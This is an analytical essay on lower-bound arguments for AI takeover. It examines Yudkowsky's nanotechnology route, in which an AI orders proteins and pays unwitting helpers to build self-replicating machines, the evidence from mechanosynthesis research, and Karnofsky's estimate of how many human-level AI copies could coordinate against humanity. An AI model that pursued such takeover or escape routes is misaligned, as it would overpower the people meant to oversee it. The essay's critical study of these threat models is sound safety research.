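# Lower-bound arguments for AI takeover: what they establish about capability and what they do not

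## What a lower-bound argument is and how to state one

A lower-bound argument for AI takeover is an argument that a sufficiently capable AI system could overpower or kill humanity, because at least one way of doing so exists. Someone who makes this argument does not claim that this way is the likely one or the best one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the phrase "my lower-bound model" in the June 2022 essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" to introduce an account of how a very powerful AI would kill everyone if nothing in its goals held it back. In that account, the AI uses molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky presented this as a lower bound, reasoning that a mind much smarter than his own might find a quicker or easier method and should do no worse.

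A lower-bound argument sets a minimum on the system's ability, not on the probability of disaster. Much of the confusion about these arguments comes from readers, and sometimes authors, who treat a bound on ability as a bound on probability.

### The form of the argument

Take a system at some level of capability C, in circumstances S: the computers it runs on, the time it has, the people and machines working against it. Take an outcome T, such as human extinction. The argument then runs:

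1. R is a route, a causal path whose steps end in T.
2. A system at capability level C, in circumstances S, can carry out R from start to finish.
3. Therefore a system at capability level C, in circumstances S, can bring about T.

The disagreement is about whether the system can carry out R from start to finish, not about the inference. A system may manage every step in isolation and still fail to complete the whole sequence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that loss-of-control scenarios in general would require AI systems to combine several capabilities, in sequence, over long periods and in the real world. Discovery counts as a step too, so if R calls for a device that no one has designed, the system has to design it.

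The same report distinguishes three necessary conditions: sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. A lower-bound argument is about capability. It includes the environment as a given in S and does not cover propensity, which needs a separate argument.

One sound route yields two bounds at once. Write $p(R)$ for the chance that the system reaches T by following route R, and $V$ for its chance on the best route open to it. A single worked example $R_0$ then gives

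$$V = \max_R \, p(R) \ge p(R_0).$$

If a system at capability level C has a feasible route to T in given circumstances, that sets a lower bound on what the system can do. It also sets an upper bound on the capability threshold, $C^*$, which is the lowest level at which T becomes feasible in those circumstances, so $C^* \le C$. The threshold may be far below C. For example, if someone shows that 10,000 copies of a system would be enough, the number required is at most 10,000, and a later author who gets the same result with 500 has tightened the bound.

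The stronger the system a lower-bound argument assumes, the easier the argument is to make and the less readers learn from it. For example, assuming a nearly omnipotent system can show only that the capability threshold for takeover lies somewhere below that level.

Both bounds also hold only for S. If the circumstances stay fixed, every system above level C can do the same. But they probably won't stay fixed, because people who have built stronger systems can also use them for defence.

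Refuting R removes the bound without establishing another, because some other route may work. Proving that no route works is much harder. Developers sometimes write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the sample claim that a system is incapable of serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it. That claim covers every route, including the ones nobody has thought of. The sample evidence for it is safety training that makes the model refuse across tested scenarios, which covers only those scenarios.

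### The comparison with software exploits

Computer security researchers have used lower-bound arguments for decades. A researcher who suspects a flaw in a program writes a proof-of-concept exploit, a small piece of code that uses the flaw to do something harmless but normally off-limits to an outsider, such as opening the calculator on someone else's machine. If the calculator opens, an attacker can do at least that much, and usually more, since code that can start a calculator can often start other programs. The attacker needs at most the researcher's level of skill. The exploit doesn't show whether any criminal will try to use the flaw.

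Security workers also grade how far such a demonstration goes. *Exploit Maturity*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, describes successive versions of a standard scale. In an older version, the lowest level is an exploit that exists only in theory. The next is proof-of-concept code that may need substantial hand-tuning by a skilled attacker, followed by functional code that works in most situations where the flaw is exploitable. The top level is code that works every time or spreads by itself. The newest version is coarser and mostly records whether anyone has published exploit code and whether anyone has attacked the flaw.

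Most published flaws have never been seen under attack. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws newly confirmed as exploited in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number of flaws published in the same months. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI assistance, Garrity could confirm attacks on 14. The share is higher over a longer period: Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* estimates that about 6% of published flaws have ever been seen under attack. Cybersecurity Dive reported that AI-generated proof-of-concept code accounted for a large part of the growth in exploits during 2025, but that much of this code did not work and so demonstrated nothing.

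These percentages show that a flaw's existence is weak evidence that anyone will exploit it. They don't estimate anything about AI takeover, because there is no comparable population of cases to count. When there are many routes, the overall rate can be high even if the rate per route is low. A ratio of 1.4% still meant 495 exploited flaws in six months, and just one of them in a company's own systems can cause it serious trouble.

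### Four strengths of "could"

Most of the slippage in this debate happens inside the word "could". It has at least four strengths:

- Physically possible: no law of nature forbids the outcome.
- Buildable: someone, some day, with enough time and money, would be able to bring it about.
- Feasible: this system can do it, with the time and resources it has and against the opponents it faces.
- Likely to succeed: if this system tried, it would probably win.

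A lower-bound argument about a particular system has to claim that a route to takeover is "feasible" for that system. One reader will take "feasible" to mean a one-in-a-thousand chance of success and another a better-than-even chance, so an author can state the probability above which a route counts, such as one in ten or one in two. Even "likely to succeed" means only that the route would probably work if the system tried it.

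In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) separates physical possibility from feasibility by imagining an all-knowing oracle. One first asks the oracle whether a cheap and simple recipe for destroying the world exists, which depends on physics and present-day technology and doesn't involve AI. One then asks whether a superintelligence, meaning a system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, could find the recipe. Nielsen's example is ice-nine, the fictional form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any ocean it touches. Water molecules in the oceans have formed an enormous number of arrangements without ever producing a seed crystal, so ice-nine is very unlikely to arise by accident. Nielsen notes that this is little evidence of whether someone could design it.

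Nielsen sees three kinds of barrier to discovering a recipe for ruin, even if one exists. Some problems may be too hard for even a superintelligence to think through. Some require resources, as the search for the Higgs boson required a giant particle accelerator. Others require experiments, because the answer depends on accidents of history, such as how human bodies happen to work, and can't be derived from theory alone. Any of these barriers can put a physically possible outcome out of reach for a given system in a given decade. Nielsen nonetheless suspects that recipes for ruin exist and that a near-future superintelligence would find them, but he says this is an intuition.

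A proof of physical possibility can turn into a forecast as people repeat it. Suppose a physicist points out that an industrial economy with no human workers would violate no law of nature, since algae already build copies of themselves out of air, water and sunlight with nobody directing them. That argument is sound. A magazine writer then reports that machines could one day run all of industry without us, which also assumes that someone can design such a system and pay for it. An advocate writes that an AI could run industry without human workers and so could safely get rid of them. This claim is about a particular system, and it depends on how many robots that system has and how many years it has before anyone objects, but nobody has supplied either number. Finally, a headline announces that AI could replace humanity, and many readers take it to mean that an AI that tried would probably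 succeed. Each of these later claims uses "could" in a stronger sense than the one before, but the only evidence for any of them is still the example of the algae.

Critics can make the same mistake in reverse, concluding that an outcome is impossible because a proposed route to it would probably fail. But most people would call a route feasible if it had a one-in-five chance of working.

### Describing a route, or arguing that one exists

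A constructive argument shows that a route exists by describing it. A non-constructive argument gives grounds for thinking that some route exists without describing it.

The board game Hex provides a clean mathematical example of a non-constructive argument. Two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect a pair of opposite sides. The game cannot end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if they were the second player. Both players can't have a guaranteed win, so the second player has no winning strategy. Since draws are impossible, the first player must have one. The proof doesn't identify a single good move. Non-constructive arguments about AI are never this rigorous, because they generalise from past contests between unequal opponents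 instead of deducing from the rules of a game.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, take the constructive approach by writing out scenarios in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans. They say their main aim is to answer the "but how?" that keeps coming up in policy debates. They sort the scenarios by who intends the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, an AI system, or nobody. Only some of these involve an AI overpowering humanity, so a reader who wants support for a takeover claim has to check which category a scenario belongs to.

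A described route is useful because critics can check it step by step. But Nielsen points out that the more fully an author describes a path to extinction, the stronger the argument and the more dangerous the document, so responsible authors stay vague and critics then fault them for it. A convincing argument also prompts people to act on it, much as a software company patches a flaw after seeing a proof of concept, so publishing R changes S.

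Nielsen adds that any route humans can describe in detail needs, by definition, no superhuman intelligence. This seems true only of fully detailed routes. A sketch can include a step like "win over the legislature" without describing any of the skill that step would take. The routes described publicly are nearly always sketches, so a reader should first look for short phrases that stand in for the hard part. A non-constructive argument has no such phrases and gives nobody a plan to follow, but it also gives a critic much less to test.

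### Choosing the outcome

What an author puts in place of T changes how much there is to prove. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of the ways such a catastrophe might come about, distinguish three end states:

- Extinction: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- Irreversible collapse: humans may survive, but they have lost for good the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation.
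- Permanent disempowerment: humans may survive and even prosper, but they have lost for good any meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction, along with any realistic way to regain it.

Extinction is very hard to establish. People live in scattered places, and some depend very little on global supply chains. A disaster that killed 99.9% of eight billion people would leave eight million. An argument for extinction must therefore include an additional mechanism that reaches the survivors, and evidence for the initial disaster is not evidence for that mechanism. "Omnicide" as Critch and Tsimerman define it is easier to establish because it requires the deaths of only "almost all" people.

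An author arguing for irreversible collapse can leave the survivors alive but has to explain why they would never rebuild. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, neither a failure to recover by a particular date nor a low estimated chance of recovery establishes permanence. Recovery also wouldn't have to reproduce today's institutions and technologies to count.

Permanent disempowerment is easier to argue for than extinction in one respect, because nobody has to die, but its permanence needs a separate argument. Extinction is already permanent, while living humans can go on voting, organising and shutting machines down for centuries. Anyone arguing for permanent disempowerment has to show why none of this would ever work. Heavy delegation to machines is not enough if people keep a practical way to take the decisions back.

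Takeover means that AI systems gain control over humanity that humans cannot reverse, whether or not anyone dies. It overlaps with the three end states but does not match any of them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. If that loss were permanent, it would be disempowerment without takeover. An AI system could also cause extinction without controlling much for long, if it killed everyone and then shut down when the power stations stopped.

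Policy documents mostly speak of "loss of control", which is broader still. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it covers situations where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* requires only that there be no clear path to regaining control, and it includes cases where humans cede control passively. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) builds its framework on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible", and adds that even the impossible cases will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe. So an author who cites a loss-of-control scenario to support a takeover claim may still need to make the whole argument for irreversibility.

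Some authors do name their outcome. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, as holding that AI could defeat humanity, meaning that we could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". He expressly excludes subtle manipulation. A route to any one of the three outcomes is enough to establish this claim, so quoting it as a claim about extinction overstates it.

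### A checklist for stating the claim

A claim precise enough to argue about answers six questions.

- Which system? Name its abilities, preferably by comparison with people or with existing models. "Superintelligent" is a start, but it leaves open whether the system can run a factory.
- How many copies, and how fast do they run?
- What access? The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a useful breakdown here: how critical the systems are that the AI works with, what channels it has to the outside world (the internet, cloud computing, other software), and what it has permission to do, such as run code, spend money or open accounts.
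- How much time, counted from when?
- Against what resistance? This includes what the defenders know, when they find out, and which AI systems they have themselves.
- To what end? Pick one of the outcomes above.

Take the sentence "A superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity." It answers the question about the system loosely and the question about the end only in appearance, since people who say "wipe out" often retreat to disempowerment under pressure. It is silent on copies, access, time and resistance. Its "could" might have any of the four strengths. One possible rewrite is:

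> One million copies of an AI system that equals the best human experts in software, engineering and negotiation could, within ten years, take control of the world's governments and armed forces in a way that humans cannot reverse. This assumes that the copies run in their developer's data centres with open internet access and permission to spend money, and that states suspect nothing for the first year and have weaker AI systems of their own. "Could" means that at least one route open to the copies has at least a one-in-four chance of success.

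The new sentence is clumsy and may well be false. A critic can now object that some state would notice within a month, or that control over armies means little without control over the people who supply them. A supporter can try to get the same result with 100,000 copies. The claim no longer includes extinction, and an author who wants to include it has to explain what happens to the last eight million people.

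## Arguing from physical law: the nanotechnology example

Yudkowsky's lower-bound model depends on molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things by putting individual molecules exactly where a designer wants them. Nobody has made such machines, but Yudkowsky includes them because the engineer K. Eric Drexler used ordinary physics to work out what they should be able to do. Physicists have since tried the first steps in the laboratory, so we can compare the argument with their results.

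### Exploratory engineering

Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler*, he likens it to the first phase of ordinary design work, when engineers sketch a concept. Ordinary engineers then make the product, but in exploratory engineering, according to LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering*, the design leads only to an understanding of what a future manufacturing process could produce.

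The method has roughly four steps:

1. Start from physics that people understand well enough to calculate with.
2. Design a device using only that physics, whether or not anyone can yet make the parts.
3. Wherever a number is uncertain, assume a pessimistic value, so that the design still works if the parts turn out worse than expected.
4. Conclude that anyone who can make the parts will be able to do at least this much.

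Drexler's example is spaceflight. In the early twentieth century, nobody had the expertise or metalworking techniques to build a large rocket, but engineers understood rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of big aluminium structures. Those who studied the matter were confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit. Robin Hanson's *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes Drexler crediting Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian pioneer of rocket theory.

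A short calculation shows why the safety margins matter. Tsiolkovsky's equation gives the speed a rocket gains by burning its fuel:

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln \frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

Here $v_e$ is the speed of the exhaust, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the rocket's mass before and after the burn. Reaching orbit takes about 9.5 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance. If the exhaust leaves at 3 km/s, a modest figure for chemical fuel, a single-stage rocket finishes its burn with 4.2% of its starting mass, which has to include the tanks, engines and cargo.

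With two stages that share the work equally, each finishes with 20.5% of its starting mass. If tanks and engines take up 10% of the starting mass at each stage, a rocket of about 90 tonnes can put one tonne into orbit. If they take up 15%, the rocket can still do this, but it has to weigh about 330 tonnes.

Someone could have done this calculation in 1910. It would have shown that a civilisation with good metalworkers could reach orbit, but not that the first satellite would launch in 1957 or how many rockets would explode before then. The same is true of nanotechnology. Oxford Martin School's *Don’t count on nanotechnology to find the ‘fix’ for C02 emissions*, an article about Drexler's work, describes the time needed to develop it as unknown. Of the four strengths of "could", exploratory engineering supports "physically possible" and partly supports "buildable".

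### What *Nanosystems* claims to bound

Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) applies the method to factories with molecular parts. Their basic operation is mechanosynthesis, in which a tool carries a few reactive atoms to a chosen spot, presses them into place so that they bond, and pulls away.

Heat is an obvious problem, because at room temperature every part of such a machine jiggles. For a part with stiffness $k$, the typical size of the jiggle is

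$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{k_B T}{k}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a tool with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so that tool will usually hit the right atom. A tool a hundred times softer strays by 0.2 nanometres and may well hit the wrong one. This is much of the reason why Drexler and his followers like diamond, which is extremely stiff.

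From many calculations of this kind, Drexler concluded that a mature system could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (a little under three hours), and that a set of factories could double its productive capacity in about the same time. The doubling matters most for a takeover argument, because at that rate one factory would become a million in less than 60 hours.

These figures describe finished machines. A Fourmilab review of another Drexler book includes the condition that such machines will work "when we figure out how to fabricate them". The comparison with rockets is weaker here than it looks, because early rocket engineers already had small rockets and sheet metal and needed bigger and better versions. In 1992 nobody had made even one of the bond-by-bond placements that Drexler's factory would perform by the trillion.

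The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that the atoms of the tool in Drexler's machines would stick to the atoms it was carrying. He called this the "sticky fingers" problem and thought it ruled the machines out. The physicist Richard Jones argued in the book *Soft Machines* that random thermal motion and self-assembly, which living cells exploit, suit the molecular scale better than tiny rigid gears. Jones's objection counts against Drexler's particular design but leaves room for other self-copying molecular machines, since cells are such machines.

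### Yudkowsky's route

Yudkowsky proposed a way for an AI to obtain Drexler's machines. An early version appears in his 2006 draft on AI and global risk, and the 2022 essay gives much the same account. An AI with internet access designs some proteins and orders them from a commercial laboratory. It pays or persuades someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI to combine them. The proteins form a crude machine that builds better machines, and eventually self-replicating ones, which spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. In the 2006 version, the AI goes from solving the protein-folding problem to having molecular nanotechnology in about a week.

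*Nanosystems* supports only part of the last stage of this chain. Drexler's factory works in a sealed vacuum on purified raw materials, whereas Yudkowsky's machines operate in the open air, using sunlight and whatever the atmosphere contains. The early steps are ordinary, because commercial laboratories already take orders over the internet and people already do odd jobs for strangers. In the middle steps, the AI has to design proteins that do what it wants, and those proteins have to form a machine that can build something better than proteins.

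For years critics focused on protein folding. A protein is a chain of small molecules whose folded shape largely determines what it does, and critics asked how even a superintelligence could predict that shape without computers the size of planets. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted folded shapes with very high accuracy on ordinary hardware. Yudkowsky remarked in the 2022 essay that people now raise the objection less often.

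He has a point, because the critics had assumed that the AI would need to compute protein folding from basic physics, and a system learned the pattern instead. But AlphaFold 2 learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over several decades. No comparable collection of examples exists for mechanosynthesis, so an AI would need a great many experiments before it could learn mechanosynthesis the same way.

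### What happened when people tried

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), the pseudonymous writer titotal, a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, examined how far the real research had got. The title uses Yudkowsky's name for the machines at the end of his route. Chemists use "diamondoid" for a family of small, cage-shaped hydrocarbons, but nanotechnology enthusiasts use it more loosely, for almost any stiff solid with a dense network of strong bonds.

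The closest thing to a research programme was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s with Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle as its main figures. They planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, use it to assemble complex structures, run many tools in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, every publication on the collaboration's list was theoretical or computational.

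In one of these papers, David Mann and colleagues simulated a tool placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool this small can only hold the atoms by bonding to them, which makes them hard to release, a problem titotal compares to laying bricks with your hand glued to each one.

Getting the carbon onto the surface is easy, because the new bonds lower the energy by about 3 electronvolts (eV). Pulling the tool away then takes about 5 eV. A machine can supply that energy, but it can't control which bonds break, and ripping the carbon back off the surface takes less energy than leaving it there. In the team's simulations, a tool with germanium atoms at its tip failed to leave the carbon behind four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time.

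Mann and colleagues thought the germanium result good enough for a proof of concept, though not for manufacturing. A later paper from the programme claimed that in a more advanced simulation, the germanium tool placed the carbon correctly every time. titotal found this odd, because it meant the atoms always ended up in the higher-energy arrangement, but didn't claim the expertise to settle the matter. The earlier simulations also showed that two loaded tools would tend to fuse if they met, and that a tool could ruin itself by pulling hydrogen off its neighbour, so a factory would have to keep its tools apart.

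Only one experimental group joined the programme, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. Its work on diamond began in 2008 and lasted ten months. Moriarty told titotal that the group got no more than a few poorly resolved images of the surface from an atomic force microscope, which scans a sample with a very fine tip.

Such tips often lose their shape. On silicon an experimenter can usually restore one with a voltage pulse or a gentle push into the surface, but on diamond the group had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it and move it back. Good diamond surfaces are also hard to prepare, and without a clear image nobody can tell whether a carbon atom has landed in the right place. The group switched to silicon, where they used the tip to flip a tiny mechanical switch.

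Moriarty told titotal that we are a "long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario. At that time, nobody had used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. titotal guessed that Drexler-style nanotechnology would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if it happened at all.

This is good evidence about how fast a small, underfunded field was moving, but much weaker evidence about chemistry. One group's ten months can't show that diamond will never work, and titotal doesn't claim they do. The history of the forecasts is more damaging to Yudkowsky. In 1999, seven years after *Nanosystems* was published, he guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010. Knowing what the finished machines could do had not helped him judge how long they would take to build.

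### Placing carbon on silicon in 2026

titotal called this line of research "fairly dead", but it has since revived. In May 2026 Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, reported placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen spots on hydrogen-coated silicon. They work at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, and Freitas and Merkle are among them. They first used voltage pulses to clear hydrogen from the target spot, then switched the voltage off and made the transfer by mechanical force alone. It worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. They also laid out nine pairs in the shape of an X, and built a four-carbon chain by adding a second pair to one that was already in place.

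The team used a method from *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) that turns the usual microscope upside down. Tall molecules on a surface serve as the tips, and a flat silicon chip moves above them. After one molecule delivers its carbon, the operators move on to a fresh one of the same design. This avoids much of the trouble Moriarty's group had with worn tips.

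The tool holds its carbon pair by a bond to a germanium atom, and the placement again works only if that bond breaks and the silicon–carbon bond holds. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the two bonds were almost equally strong, at 5.200 and 5.139 eV respectively, which if anything slightly favoured failure. In the laboratory, though, the germanium–carbon bond nearly always broke.

Small changes in the set-up made a big difference. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same kind of tool on bare silicon. It delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often tore a silicon atom out of the surface instead. When they replaced the germanium atom with carbon and shortened the molecule's legs, the new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. They had expected the swap to favor removal, but had to run the experiment to find out how strongly.

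So the claim that placing a single pair of carbon atoms is too hard no longer stands, at least on silicon. But there is still a long way to go. The team worked at 4 degrees above absolute zero and moved one pair at a time. At a 93% success rate, the chance of ten perfect placements in a row is about half, and the chance of a hundred is about one in a thousand. A cube of diamond the size of a bacterium contains more than 100 billion atoms. The experimenters can see their mistakes and correct some of them, so errors need not accumulate this quickly, but a self-copying machine would have to check its own work.

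MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026), in *Electron-Induced Formation of C$_{2}$ on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, made the same carbon structure on silicon by a different method, which helps confirm what Cowie's team saw. But the company, which hopes to sell this technology, keeps the data from that study private, so outsiders can't yet examine it.

### A million superintelligences and a few years

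Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who posted as kokotajlod, replied to titotal that the post missed the main point. He agreed that ordinary human science probably wouldn't produce molecular nanotechnology in our lifetimes, but asked whether a million superintelligences could work it out in a few years or less. He and titotal then gave probabilities in the comments that both described as guesses.

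| Question | Strength of "could" | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a self-copying, general-purpose factory of diamond-like material possible at all? | Physically possible | About 80% | 0–10% |
| Is something of the kind possible in any material? | Physically possible | About 95% | Above 95% |
| If it is possible, could a galaxy of superintelligences build it in a million years? | Buildable | "Of course" | Almost certain |
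| Could a million superintelligences build it within a few years? | Feasible | About 50% | Probably not |

Kokotajlo separately gave about a 50% chance that some very powerful factory of this kind would ever appear, and about a 5% chance that it would be diamond-like. He thought that even if diamond is the best material in theory, one that was good enough would probably take far less work.

Kokotajlo and titotal gave similar figures for "any material", but they were estimating slightly different things. Kokotajlo meant a device far more impressive and programmable than ordinary life. titotal meant anything self-replicating that is more impressive than bacteria and viruses, and said that nobody knows how impressive such things can get. Another commenter, Muireall, explained why the difference matters. Without diamond's stiffness, a machine would probably work much as a cell does, with parts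 that drift into place, steps that sometimes fail, and a lot of machinery for repair.

They disagree, then, about physical possibility for diamond and mostly about feasibility for other materials. Moriarty's verdict and titotal's 60 years are predictions about what human researchers will manage at their present pace, not directly about possibility or feasibility. Someone could accept both predictions and still think that a million superintelligences would need only three years.

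The argument over feasibility is about what would slow the superintelligences down. Kokotajlo named three candidates: clever ideas, computing power and experiments. He expected a million superintelligences to come up with clever ideas easily, but couldn't decide whether computing power or experiments would be the bottleneck. titotal thought it would be experiments. An AI that relies on people in a laboratory has to work at their pace. To do without them, it would first need an automated laboratory, which people would have to build and which would probably take more than a few years.

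Kokotajlo answered that the people would only do manual work, and that with an obedient nation to help, the laboratory might take a year or two. titotal doubted that a whole nation would keep the secret, and asked why an AI with that much control over people would need nanotechnology.

Kokotajlo replied that he had never assumed the nanotechnology would come before the takeover. As titotal pointed out, machines that an AI can build only after it has taken over can't help it take over. Kokotajlo can still believe that the AI would win by some other method, but he needs an argument for that, and *Nanosystems* doesn't provide one.

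Yudkowsky joined the thread in November 2023. He wrote that he had mostly switched to saying "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of any known way to build diamond lattices by mechanosynthesis. titotal thought the new term was worse. Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, are the most common bonds in organic chemistry, and ordinary bacteria are full of them.

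Yudkowsky later agreed that he had worded one of his claims about biology's weak bonds badly, but he kept his main claim that molecular machines much stronger than living cells are physically possible, and that this sets a lower bound on how a superintelligence could kill us. Dropping diamond makes that claim easier to defend, but it also means that nobody can test it by checking the results of diamond research. It doesn't settle the dispute about feasibility.

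### How far design can replace experiment

A superintelligence would hardly need a laboratory if it could get a design right on paper, but titotal doubts that theory can go that far. Nobody can solve the quantum equations exactly for systems of this size, the computation needed for approximations grows quickly, and a single high-quality simulation can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. In the 2026 carbon work, for example, calculation left a near-tie between the two bond strengths, and an experiment resolved it.

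AI systems have got further with designing proteins. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general-purpose models that design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the laboratory results in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets, and specialised models then supplied the sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) attached to their target, with at least one success for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a 19% success rate.

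The models did much better when they had a working protein to start from. In a second round, they redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody-like proteins, and 128 of 182 new sequences attached to their targets.

These results are relevant to one step in Yudkowsky's route, the design of proteins that do a chosen job. A general-purpose model can now do some of that work, which would have sounded fanciful when he wrote the 2006 draft. But the proteins in these tests only had to bind to a target. Those in his route have to fit together into a machine that takes instructions and builds other machines, which is far harder to design. The tests also did not cover the step from proteins to stiffer materials, the self-copying, or the spread around the world before anyone notices.

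The 10.9% figure gives a rough idea of how much testing helps. Imagine a machine with ten different protein parts, each as hard to design as one of these binders, and suppose successes and failures are independent. If a designer orders one version of each part and combines them untested, all ten will work about once in four billion tries. If the designer can test 40 versions of each part separately, 400 tests in all, the chance of getting ten working parts is about 90%. A better designer would need fewer tests, and a superintelligence might need far fewer. But real parts also have to work together, which requires further tests that this calculation leaves out.

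Four hundred tests is ordinary work for a laboratory, but somebody has to run them and report the results. Biology has been slower than mathematics or physics to benefit from AI for this reason, according to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025). Yudkowsky's outline has one helper mixing one set of ingredients, with no failed batches. Anyone who defends the route as feasible needs to say what laboratory the AI can use, how many rounds of testing it gets, and why the people running the tests don't work out what the tests are for.

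## Arguing from numbers: many copies of a human-level system

An argument that AI could take over need not assume molecular machines, or even superintelligence. In the 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky assumed AI systems only about as capable as people and argued that there could be enough of them to defeat humanity. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, expected the usual argument from superintelligence to convince many readers and offered this one to the rest.

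Karnofsky asked readers to assume that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AI systems that coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity. He left the reason for later essays, though he thought the capability alone should worry us. The coordination is therefore part of the circumstances S, and he had to show that human-level systems already united against us could take over, which need not involve extinction.

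### From training compute to copies

A developer trains a model once, at enormous expense, and each copy then costs very little to run by comparison. When training ends, the same hardware can run copies instead. The amount of work it can supply is

$$\text{copy-years} = \frac{\text{operations used in training}}{\text{operations one copy uses in a year}}$$

Karnofsky adapted his inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computing needs of advanced AI partly by comparison with the human brain. He supposed that around 2036 somebody trains a system that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. Training takes $10^{30}$ operations, and each copy then uses $10^{14}$ operations per second. A year has about $3.2 \times 10^7$ seconds, so

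$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14} \times 3.2 \times 10^{7}} \approx 3 \times 10^{8}$$

This agrees with the 300 million years in his footnote and the "several hundred million copies for about a year each" in his main text. He chose figures consistent with an early arrival date and noted that Cotra's central assumptions would give a larger number.

The number of copies that can run at once also depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the machines can run about 300 million copies. If it took three months, the machines must be four times as powerful, so they can run about 1.2 billion.

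Karnofsky wrote that his figure is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population, which he put at about 5 billion. The comparison with Google is the fairest, because the copies could do most of what Google's staff do but not most of what soldiers do.

Karnofsky's figure of three hundred million copies is only a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and work out how to run more copies on the hardware they have. He thought this could quickly lead to billions of copies.

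### The estimate in 2026

The largest training run listed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, trained Grok 4, a 2025 model, and used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Newer models have probably used more. By Karnofsky's estimate of the compute each copy needs, that many operations could run about 160,000 copies for a year, roughly the number of people who work at one very large technology company.

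The $10^{30}$ figure is 2,000 times larger, but training runs may reach it ahead of his schedule. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the first run of $10^{30}$ operations would come in about 2030. Growth might well slow. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that quarterly sales of AI chips, measured by the computing power they add, have risen only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training runs grew only that fast, they would reach $10^{30}$ in late 2033, still before 2036.

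The compute needed to run one copy is harder to check, because nobody knows how many operations amount to one worker. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, estimates the number of workers from tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, they produce about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5 was doing the work of 80 million people. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which gives only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

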